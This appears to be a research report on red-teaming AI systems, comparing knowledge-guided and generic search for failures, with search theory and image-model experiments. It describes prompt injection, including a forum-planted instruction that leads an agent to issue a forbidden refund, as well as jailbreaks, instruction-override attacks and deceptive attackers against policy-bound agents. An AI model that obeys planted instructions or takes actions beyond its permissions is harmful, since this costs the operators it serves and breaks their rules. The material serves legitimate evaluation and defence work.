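# Task-specific priors versus generic objectives in red-teaming AI systems

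## What a red-team search consists of, and where knowledge enters it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. It began in the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. It later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning, as *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recounts. In AI the attack is usually an input, such as a typed message or an altered image. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and notes that AI red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour.

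No red team can test every input. Even a short message to a chatbot has more possible wordings than any computer could run through, so people have to decide what to try first. They can use a *task-specific prior*, which is knowledge about the task, the target or its likely weaknesses that makes a search try some inputs before others. A tester who has worked on a refunds desk knows which rules staff tend to bend. Alternatively, they can use a *generic objective*, a search signal that is the same for any target, such as a loss or a success score. Researchers have found serious failures both ways, but it is much less clear whether the two ways find the same failures. This matters to a developer whose generic search finds nothing, because someone who understood the product might still find failures.

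### The five parts

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes automated red-teaming as a search problem with a state space, a goal and an operation that moves the search from one state to the next. A finer division is more useful here, because people can put knowledge into one part of a search and leave the rest generic. The *search space* is the set of inputs the search may try. The *starting points* are the inputs it begins from. The *proposal distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it picks the next input. The *objective* is the score that steers it, and the *oracle* is the test, judge model or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. One model often serves as both objective and oracle, but an objective can give partial credit for a near miss, while an oracle gives only a yes or no.

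Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot can look up orders and has access to a refund function, but under the shop's rules only human staff may issue refunds. A red team would look for cases where the chatbot issues a refund by itself.

| Part | Generic choice | Knowledge-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Any single message up to a fixed length | Whole conversations, plus the order notes and web pages that the chatbot reads |
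| Starting points | Random text, or a plain request for a refund | Old complaints in which human staff bent the rules |
| Proposal distribution | Swap words at random, all with equal probability | Favour messages that touch the exceptions in the refund policy |
| Objective | The probability that the reply opens with agreement | Progress through the steps that come before a refund |
| Oracle | A general judge model that rates the reply as harmful or harmless | A check of the order database for refunds that no employee approved |

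The last row matters because a general harm classifier would not flag a polite message confirming a refund, so the red team could trigger the failure a hundred times and record none of them. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested a very similar target, an airline's customer-service agent with rules about cancellations and refunds, and had to build the oracle before attacking it. They ran an agent without any policy on 50 existing customer requests, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected every difference by hand. Twenty requests involved a real breach of policy. They then counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it merely got confused and did nothing useful. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a newer test of the same kind of agent, pairs an honest refund request with an adversarial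 one about the same order.

Sometimes nobody can specify the oracle in advance. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) assumes a red team that has only a rough idea of what failure might look like. The team first samples the model's range of behaviour, then builds a measure of bad behaviour for that particular model, and then runs an automated attack against the measure. The attack can be entirely generic because the knowledge enters in the first two steps.

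Other work separates the parts in different places. *Value Probes* (2026) treats an audit as a search over a tree of possible conversations, in which each possible next message from the attacker is a branch and a judge model's score is the reward. The method for exploring the tree is separate from the estimate of how promising a branch is, so researchers can replace either one alone. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) uses a critic, which diagnoses why an attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. It finds that the target is useful for diagnosing failed attacks but poor at turning the diagnosis into a better attack.

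### Common kinds of attack

Many generic searches rely on gradients. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some chosen output, and its *gradient* shows how the loss would change if each number in the input rose slightly. A *first-order attack* uses the gradient to change the input step by step. This works well for images, because a pixel can get slightly brighter, but text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient method for language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens at each position, and then tests the shortlist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for optimising a 20-token suffix at 256,000 queries, from 500 steps of 512 queries each. The attacker also needs *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's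 internals. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only outputs, sometimes with their probabilities.

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that makes a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a case similar to the shop example. An agent running on GPT-5.2 was asked to summarise a thread on a telecom company's forum. An attacker had planted instructions in the thread, and the agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded before it returned an ordinary summary.

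An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker has redesigned with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method. Gradients, reinforcement learning (training by reward), evolutionary search and human ingenuity can all drive the loop. Nasr and colleagues used general-purpose search methods, but chose and tuned them for each defence. They broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

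*Fuzzing* is the equivalent in ordinary software: testers run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for problems. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. The paper's general model of a fuzzer closely matches the five parts. It has an input space that must extend beyond what the program expects, seeds to start from, a generator of new test cases, and a "bug oracle" that decides whether a run broke a security rule. Many modern fuzzers also steer by *coverage*, the share of some declared set that a test has exercised. In software the set is usually the branches of the code; for AI systems it may be neurons or attack strategies. Coverage is a generic objective because every program has branches. A tester who gives the same fuzzer the grammar of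 a file format adds a task-specific prior.

### A matter of degree

Pure cases are rare. If a program randomly varies the wording of a handwritten jailbreak template, its proposals are blind, but they all stay close to a starting point that a person chose. Lin and colleagues list 20 automated attack methods, eight of which start from such templates, which users had mostly discovered by trial and error.

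The objective can also contain knowledge. Several methods on the same list do not score harmful content. They use a stand-in goal, such as making the model's reply begin with a phrase of agreement, because people had noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on. The score therefore contains a human discovery about how these models fail, even though it looks neutral and runs unchanged on any language model. Lin and colleagues point out that stand-in goals shrink the search and speed it up, and that at least one popular stand-in, the linguistic complexity of the request, tracks real success much better on some models than on others.

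A language model used as an attacker brings a *learned prior*, which is knowledge of likely weaknesses held in the model's weights instead of being written in by a person. It does this even when the reward is completely generic. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a large model a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions to put to someone, and sampled half a million questions from it. They sent these to a chatbot, and a trained classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Nobody had told the attacking model what would provoke the chatbot, but it had learned from its training text what people ask each other. A generator of random characters would hardly ever have produced a question. The learned prior also has blind spots, because, as Perez and colleagues warn, a biased attacker puts more probability on some topics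 and groups than on others.

People then shape the learned prior through the instructions they write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and method fixed, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Putting more specific knowledge into the instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. Against one heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a particular severe harm, apparently because the specific request triggered refusals. For psychological harm, across all five models, the most specific instructions worked best (22.7%, against 20.7% for the broadest and 16.0% for those in between).

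Instructions with worked examples also succeeded more often than those without, 21.7% against 14.4%, while those with explicit definitions of harm succeeded less often. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because the examples and definitions came with five source templates that also differed in other ways. Short instructions did better than medium-length ones. One explanation Feffer and colleagues offer is that a short instruction leaves the attacker free to use its own priors. If so, adding a little human knowledge to an instruction can stop the attacker from using a larger amount of its own.

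So "generic" and "knowledge-based" describe the parts of a search more than the whole. A fair experiment changes one part and keeps the other four fixed. Nakash and colleagues came close to this with CRAFT, an attacker that reads the airline's policy, plans a deception and then talks to the agent. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. It succeeded in 55.0% without the component that picks out the relevant policy passages, and in 46.6% without the planner. On 20 tasks with four attempts each, the policy component accounted for about 12 successes out of 80, fewer than the planner did.

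### Success rate and overlap

Most studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases (or of attempts, where a study says so) in which an attack produces the failure. Comparing two methods' rates doesn't show which failures one finds and the other misses. If method A breaks 60% of the test cases and method B breaks 40%, B's cases may all be among A's, or the two sets may not overlap at all. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a list of the cases each method broke.

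In the airline study, CRAFT broke 70.0% of tasks on one try, and the general-purpose attacks broke between 35.0% and 50.0%. With four tries, CRAFT reached 85.0% (17 of 20 tasks), and a generic attack that orders the agent to override its instructions reached 70.0% (14 of 20). Both methods must have broken at least 11 of the same tasks, since 17 + 14 − 20 = 11. CRAFT therefore broke three to six tasks that the generic attack did not. The generic attack broke between zero and three that CRAFT did not, so the published rates don't show whether it added anything. Nakash and colleagues conclude that generic red-teaming risks a false sense of safety, and their numbers support that for one-try testing.

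Even a complete list of broken tasks could mislead, because two methods can break the same task through different *failure regions*, the sets of inputs that each trigger one particular failure. Many successful attacks can also exploit a single weakness. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacking model with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward, and the best version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had settled on one line of questioning that worked, a problem called *mode collapse*. Its success rate was more than ten times the plain sampler's, but it may well have found fewer distinct weaknesses. Perez and colleagues also saw a hint that people and machines search in different places, since 36% of the questions from paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared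 with at most 19% for the trained attackers. However, this is a difference in inputs, and they did not compare the failures those inputs triggered.

Overlap means little unless both methods had the same budget of queries, computing time or human hours. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 sampled replies per request and needed only one success, while GCG had a single reply. A request that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap might reflect only the number of tries. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that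 model, with a slightly different judge. Plain repetition might therefore have found many of the failures credited to clever attacks.

Counting tries is only a rough way to match effort. CRAFT runs several planning steps before its first message, and comparing methods at four tries each leaves those steps out. Hours of human work are even harder to convert into queries.

The methods also need the same oracle, and its false positive and false negative rates have to be the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail exactly half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen between attack methods. Attacks that append gibberish may produce confused replies that a judge wrongly counts as successes, and in an overlap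 table those would look like failures that only the gibberish attack can find.

Results also vary by chance. CRAFT rises from 70% on one try to 85% on four, so a single run misses tasks that another run would break. A difference between methods A and B is only interesting if it is larger than the difference between two runs of A, and few studies check this.

Nobody knows the full list of failures in a real system, so some researchers deliberately build in a failure, called a *planted fault*, and score testers on whether they find it. This gives the comparison a known answer, but planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

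### Missed at this budget, or out of reach

A search can miss a failure for two reasons. The failure region may be so small that the search was unlikely to hit it in the time available. A larger budget fixes this in principle, although the wait can be absurdly long. Or the search may give the region zero probability, in which case no budget is enough. This can easily happen. In the forum case, a red team that attacks the agent only by typing messages as a customer can run for a year without finding a weakness in how the agent handles forum threads. A better objective or a faster computer would not help, because the search space does not include forum threads.

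A search can also miss a failure because its oracle doesn't recognize it. In the shop example, a search judged by a general harm classifier may trigger the forbidden refund repeatedly and still report no failures. Testers can check for this with little effort by issuing a forbidden refund by hand and seeing whether the oracle flags it. They can check the search space in a similar way, by writing down one input that an informed attacker would use and asking whether the search could have generated it.

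The two explanations are harder to tell apart when a language model proposes the test cases. The model gives nearly every string some probability, so it could in principle write almost any message, but one that it would write once in a trillion samples is out of reach in practice. Perez and colleagues therefore describe a search in which no test case causes harm as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Feffer and colleagues apply the same limit to instructions, arguing that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its testers were never asked to look for.

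## What search theory predicts

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Neither knowledge nor a clever objective could help a red team if this result applied to real AI systems, but it depends on a condition that those systems are very unlikely to meet. The way they violate it shows what knowledge a search requires.

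### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is about black-box search, in which the searcher learns about the target only by trying inputs and seeing their scores. The sets of inputs and possible scores are finite, and an *objective function* gives each input its score. A search method uses the inputs tried so far and their scores to pick an input it hasn't tried. After *m* tries it has a list of *m* scores, and any measure of its success, such as the best score so far, depends only on that list. Wolpert and Macready showed that if you add up the probability of getting any particular list over all possible objective functions, the total is the same for every search method.

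If every function from inputs to scores is equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the inputs not yet tried. A search that always moves to the best-scoring neighbour of its current input therefore does no better on average than one that moves to the worst-scoring neighbour, and neither beats picking inputs at random.

Suppose the shop's chatbot could receive only four messages, and exactly one triggers a forbidden refund. If each of the four is equally likely to be the bad one, every order of testing takes 2.5 tries on average, since (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Now suppose the bad message must be one of the two that mention an exception in the refund policy. A tester who knows this and tries those two first needs 1.5 tries on average, one fewer than before. A tester who wrongly suspects the other two and tries them first needs 3.5, one more than before.

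A later version of the theorem explains why these cases differ. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if every way of shuffling a function's scores among the inputs produces a function in the set. The four functions that each have one bad message form a closed set. The two functions in which the bad message mentions an exception do not, because a shuffle can move the bad score to a message that doesn't mention one. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

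Very few sets are closed. With four inputs and two possible scores, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the numbers of inputs and scores grow. That doesn't prove much about real systems, since nobody picks a real system by drawing a set at random. They argue more convincingly that in most practical problems some inputs are neighbours, and neighbours never differ in score by the largest possible amount. A shuffle could put the best and worst scores on neighbouring inputs, so the set can't be closed. AI systems probably have this kind of structure too, since nobody red-teams a chatbot whose replies have been shuffled among all possible messages. In such a chatbot, a question about opening hours might get an answer about delivery, and an extra comma might change the reply completely.

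Igel and Toussaint also cover the case in which some functions are more likely than others. The tie then holds only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a red team with good reason to expect failures in one place more than another.

However, as *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) points out, breaking the condition guarantees only that some two methods differ on some measure of performance. It doesn't establish which method to use. Wolpert and Macready similarly argue that a problem's structure is no reason to prefer a particular method unless the searcher knows the structure and builds it into the search. They treat a class of problems as one vector and a search method as another, and show that the method's expected performance depends on how closely the two align. On this view, a generic objective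 also assumes some structure, but the assumption is weaker and applies more widely. A gradient attack, for example, assumes that the loss is smooth.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit chatbots badly. The theorem counts only distinct inputs, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that it doesn't cover methods that revisit inputs. It also assumes that each input has a fixed score, but a chatbot can refuse a request 49 times and comply on the 50th. So the theorem is best read as a warning against claims that one attack is better in general. Wolpert and Macready caution against generalizing from results on a few sample problems, and most comparisons of attack methods rely on such results.

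### The chance of hitting a rare failure

The theorem compares averages over many problems, but a red team faces one system with particular failures. Suppose that each test case is an independent draw from the proposal distribution, and that a failure region has total probability *p* under that distribution. One draw misses the region with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

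1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent draw has a small chance *p* of a hit, the chance of at least one hit in *n* draws is very close to 1 − e^(−*pn*), so it depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *n*. If *p* is one in a million and the team makes 100,000 draws, the chance of a hit is about 9.5%. Reaching 95% would take about three million draws.

A prior changes *p*. If it makes the region 100 times likelier, the same 100,000 draws find the failure more than 99.9% of the time. If it excludes the region, the chance is zero. The team can protect itself by spending part of the budget on generic draws:

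| How the team spends 100,000 draws | Prior makes the region 100 times likelier | Prior excludes the region |
|---|---|---|
| All generic | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All guided by the prior | 99.995% | 0% |
| 80,000 guided, 20,000 generic | 99.97% | 2.0% |

Probabilities add up to 1, so a prior that favours some inputs must give less probability to others. This raises the chance of hitting some failure regions and lowers the chance of hitting others. Theory therefore predicts that, with a limited budget, informed searches should find some failures that generic ones miss, and miss some that generic ones find. It can't predict how many of each there will be in a real system, because that depends on how well people's suspicions match the actual failures.

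One reason *p* can be so small is that failures often need two unlikely things to happen together. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which studies the testing of vehicles and other physical systems, calls this multiplicative rarity. In one of its examples, the search has to steer a tractor and trailer into a goal position. Only a narrow range of steering sequences gets the vehicle near the goal, and only some of those leave both the tractor and the trailer at the right angle. If each condition has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the combination has a one-in-a-million chance. The paper shows that a search that first picks an input and then simulates the response has this problem even with a perfect model of how the system responds to each input. The search still has to concentrate on the right inputs, and knowing only the first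 condition could make it up to a thousand times faster.

The value of *p* also depends on who is choosing the inputs. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) discusses game simulators that a language model writes and developers check against randomly played games. If an unusual rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, *N* games miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. A planning program that uses the simulator to choose good moves may steer the game into situations where the rule applies, so an error that random play almost never reaches can come up regularly in competent play. The same applies to a chatbot whose users are looking for a way to get a refund. The formula also limits what a team can conclude when it finds nothing, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses for rare failures.

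### Mixing guided and generic search

Statisticians have long used the kind of split shown in the table. In *importance sampling*, they draw more often from the region where they expect rare events, then correct for this by weighting each result by the input's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the guided search. The estimate becomes unreliable if the guided search almost never tries an input that matters, because that input's weight is then enormous and a single draw can dominate the estimate.

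*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits the statistician Hesterberg with a remedy, the *defensive mixture*, which keeps the ordinary distribution as a fixed part of the search. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) writes a general version as

(1 − δ) × learned proposal + δ × fixed reference distribution,

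where δ is the share of draws that come from the reference. If the reference is the ordinary distribution and δ is one fifth, no input is ever less than a fifth as likely as it was before, so no weight can exceed 5. For a red team this means that even a completely wrong prior makes the expected wait for a failure at most five times as long as generic search alone. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same device in a search for rare failures, since bounded weights are what allow it to put a guaranteed limit on the failure probability.

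Whether a team should keep some draws generic, as protection against a wrong prior, depends on how strong the prior is. In the table, keeping a fifth of the draws generic lowers the chance of success by less than 0.03 percentage points if the prior is right and raises it by 2 points if the prior is wrong. The split therefore gives a better overall chance than guided search alone unless the team is more than about 98.6% sure of its prior. But if a correct prior makes the region only ten times as likely to be drawn, guided search alone succeeds 63.2% of the time when the prior is right, and the split succeeds 56.0% of the time. The split then lowers the chance of success by 7 points if the prior is right and raises it by 2 if the prior is wrong, so it is better only if the team gives its prior less than about a 21% chance of being right. These figures assume a single failure region. A team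 that expects many different failures, some in places it hasn't thought of, has more reason to keep some draws generic, although those draws still can't reach failures outside the search space.

### Dividing inputs by knowledge, or sampling at random

Software engineers have argued about this choice for decades. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books of the late 1970s. One recommended random testing for the final test of a program, and the other called it probably the poorest method available. The alternative was *partition testing*, in which testers use what they know about a program to divide its inputs into classes and test at least one input from each.

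In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random and partition testing in simulations, and the results surprised many of their colleagues. One simulation divided a program's inputs into 25 classes, with one partition test in each. In each class, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly all inputs; otherwise it failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing did only slightly better, and 32 random tests did as well as the 25 partition tests. Duran and Ntafos suggested that random testing might often be more efficient, because nobody has to devise the classes.

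Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the number of classes, the number of tests and the failure rates, and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Their simplest model helps explain why the gap is so small. Suppose a random input is equally likely to fall in any of many classes, and every input in one class fails while no others do. One test per class is certain to find the failure, which is the best possible result for partition testing. The same number of random tests finds it about 63% of the time.

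Random testing fell further behind partition testing when Hamlet and Taylor made failures more likely in the classes that random inputs rarely reached. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely, which covering every feature evenly doesn't do. They proposed "suspicion testing", which in this report's terms uses a task-specific prior. It concentrates tests on code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures, late changes, and any part that makes a designer uneasy.

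Suppose the shop's chatbot can receive 1,000 different messages, ten of which trigger a forbidden refund. The team can run ten tests, and it suspects the 100 messages that mention policy exceptions. It could run five tests on those messages and five on the other 900, or it could divide the tests in proportion to the size of each group, with one test for the 100 and nine for the 900.

| Where the ten failures are | Ten random tests | Five tests in each class | One test in the small class, nine in the large |
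|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 100 suspected messages | 9.6% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| All among the other 900 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

If the failures are in the small class, as the team suspects, dividing the tests equally between the classes makes success more than four times as likely. If the suspicion is wrong, the chance of success falls by almost half. Equal division still raises the chance of success on average if the team thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the failures are in the small class. That class contains 10% of the messages, so a suspicion only slightly better than chance is enough.

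*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) gave the first formal analysis of such cases. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, partition testing does well when some class has a high density of failures, but can do many times worse than random testing when the failures are in classes that get too few tests. They also report a proof that proportional allocation, shown in the last column, is the only way of dividing tests that is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie. The table shows how small its advantage over random testing can be, and any larger advantage requires guessing where the failures are.

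*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) defended the usefulness of partition testing and argued that some of the earlier conclusions against it were incorrect. Hamlet and Taylor also acknowledged that the programs in Duran and Ntafos's simulations failed on about 4% of inputs, far more often than released software should. Almost any method quickly finds a failure when failures are that common, so the simulations had little chance of showing how much prior knowledge helps in finding rare ones.

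### When a prior is worth its cost

Informed searches usually cost more, both in preparation and per message. Let one generic query cost 1 unit, and let the whole budget be *B* units. An informed search spends *F* units on preparation and *c* units on each query, and its prior makes the failure region *r* times likelier. The generic search makes *B* draws, and the informed search makes (*B* − *F*)/*c* draws that are each *r* times as likely to hit. For rare failures, the prior pays when

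*r* > *c* × *B*/(*B* − *F*).

If preparation uses none of the budget, the prior only has to improve the odds by a larger factor than it increases the budget used per query. Suppose that *B* is enough for 100,000 generic queries, preparation uses half of it, and each informed query uses ten times as much as a generic one. To beat generic search, the prior then has to make each query more than 20 times likelier to hit the failure region. If a generic query has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the region and the prior makes that 100 times likelier, the remaining 5,000 informed queries find the failure 39% of the time, against 9.5% for the generic search. If the prior makes it only ten times likelier, they find the failure 4.9% of the time, which is worse than generic search. A team can also reuse its preparation, such as by applying what it learned from studying one refund policy to every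 later version of the chatbot.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, found that even an ideal systematic method can be slower than random testing if each of its tests takes too long. Their ideal method sorts inputs that behave alike into classes without error and tests each class once, taking *c* times as long per test as random testing. Suppose the goal is to test classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. Random testing is expected to reach that goal sooner if *c* is more than 1/(e*x*(1 − *x*)). For 90% of inputs the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds for the systematic method to be faster.

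The results are similar when counting errors found. In one of Böhme and Paul's examples, there are 1,000 classes of equal size, 15 of which contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found 8.2 errors on average and systematic testing has found 6. After 1,600 units, both have found 12. Systematic testing then leads, because random testing keeps returning to classes it has already tried. Böhme and Paul therefore designed a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when that is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

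Knowledge is worth much more when failures are very rare. Böhme and Paul's limit on *c* for finding errors depends on the size of the smallest class that contains one. If there are 1,000 classes and that class holds only one input in a billion, the limit can rise to about a million times the effort of a random test. So it is sensible to clear out common failures with quick generic testing and save the knowledge that takes more effort to apply for the rare ones that remain. But this assumes that the systematic method has the right classes, which no real method can guarantee.

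### What a gradient needs in order to help

So far the generic search has made no use of its failed attempts. With a good score, it can use them to find a working attack in far fewer tries. Suppose an attack consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations works. The chance of guessing it is again about one in a million. If the only feedback is success or failure, a search that never repeats itself needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the score is the number of correct choices, a search with no knowledge of the task can change one choice at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and finish within 21 tries.

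A gradient helps in the same way when the input is a set of numbers. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the loss measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and the attacker tries to raise it. For this to work, the loss has to change smoothly, so that its slope at the current image predicts the effect of a small step. A path of permitted images also has to lead upwards from the starting point to a failure, or the attack may get stuck on a small peak where every nearby step lowers the loss. Finally, a higher loss has to mean that a failure is closer. Researchers have to measure whether real loss surfaces meet these conditions, as they have for image models.

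For some failures, the score gives a search no guidance. Böhme and Paul mention a program branch that runs only when a variable equals exactly 780234. If the score depends only on whether the branch ran, every other value scores the same, so the scores can't guide a search toward the right one. A random guess at a 32-bit number has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, while a tester who can read the code needs only one try. A hidden trigger phrase in a language model could pose the same problem if near matches don't affect the score.

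A misleading score is worse than a flat one. Khandait and colleagues analyse *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each test case by e^(β*S*), where *S* is its score and β sets how strongly the score steers the search, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This multiplies the chance of drawing a failure by the average of e^(β*S*) among failures divided by its average among all test cases. This factor plays the same role as *r* does for a prior, so a generic score and human knowledge can be compared on one scale. The factor is above 1 if failures score higher than other cases and below 1 if they score lower, in which case the search moves away from them. A general harm score would have this effect in the shop example, because it would steer the search towards rude replies and away from polite refunds.

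Text is harder to search this way because words don't change by small steps, so greedy coordinate gradient can use the gradient only as a rough guide. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies gradient-guided sampling to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, which vary continuously. But users can't enter activations directly, so a red team that finds a failure there would still need to find words that produce it.

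## Controlled comparisons on image models

Image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture, are useful for measuring when gradients help a search, because experimenters can change the search while keeping the model, the pictures and the oracle the same. The oracle is also simple and needs no judge model. If a slightly altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog, any other label is a failure. Most studies report the model's accuracy under attack, which is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one, so a lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

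### Rotating and shifting pictures

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose only three numbers: a rotation angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Each shift could be at most about a tenth of the image's size, or three pixels in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

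They searched this space in three ways. The first-order attack started from a random setting and took 200 steps along the gradient of the loss. The random attack tried ten random settings and kept the worst. The grid attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained models under each attack on CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the larger photographs of ImageNet.

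| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient attack needs white-box access, yet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it did about as well as a single random setting. The grid used more tries than the gradient attack, but the ten random settings used far fewer, so budget can't explain why the gradient attack did worse. It did even worse on an ImageNet model trained with randomly rotated and shifted pictures, which scored 66.0% without an attack and 66.1% under the gradient attack. A team that relied on the gradient attack would have concluded that rotations and shifts didn't harm this model, although the grid cut its accuracy to 32.9%.

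To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few pictures as the angle and shift changed. The surfaces are *non-concave*, with many low peaks rather than a single hill, and the attack gets stuck on these peaks while the model still gives the right label. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a model also tend to lie in separate patches with harmless angles between them. The attack can vary only three numbers, so it probably has few ways around a low peak.

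Random settings don't get stuck in this way, but they miss small failure regions. If every CIFAR-10 picture were equally easy to attack, ten random settings would have reduced accuracy to about 0.7% (0.609¹⁰ ≈ 0.007). Accuracy was actually 20.1%, so some pictures have many settings that fool the model and others have few. The grid found most of the remaining failures. In such a small space, the grid comes close to listing every failure, which researchers can otherwise do only by planting triggers in a classifier.

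The useful knowledge was in the choice of search space, and none of the three methods used knowledge of the classifier's weaknesses. Engstrom and colleagues knew that people recognize a slightly tilted object and that cameras rarely centre objects perfectly. This let them search over three numbers instead of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, so they could try almost every combination.

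Most earlier work had instead limited how much each pixel could change. A small rotation usually exceeds such a limit because it moves the edges of objects, which changes some pixels greatly. A pixel attack therefore can't find most of these failures, however long it searches. Training a model to resist pixel attacks doesn't remove these failures either. An MNIST model trained this way scored 98.7% without an attack but 1.2% on the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary model.

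### A runway-finding system

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a similar comparison on a system that helps an aircraft land. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The attacker could roll the camera and, in some tests, change the contrast. An error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure.

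On 100 images, a gradient attack did no better than random search when the only change allowed was rolling the camera, and did worse when contrast could also change. The best method was a global search, which divides the range of settings into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst setting. With rolls of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error under the gradient attack levelled off at around 500 metres, while the global search passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

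The difference could matter for certification. Theau and Ducoffe also looked for the roll angle at which more than 90% of images failed. The global search found it at about 15 degrees when the aircraft was close to the runway and about 30 degrees at longer distances. At most distances, the gradient attack found no such angle up to the experiment's limit of 45 degrees.

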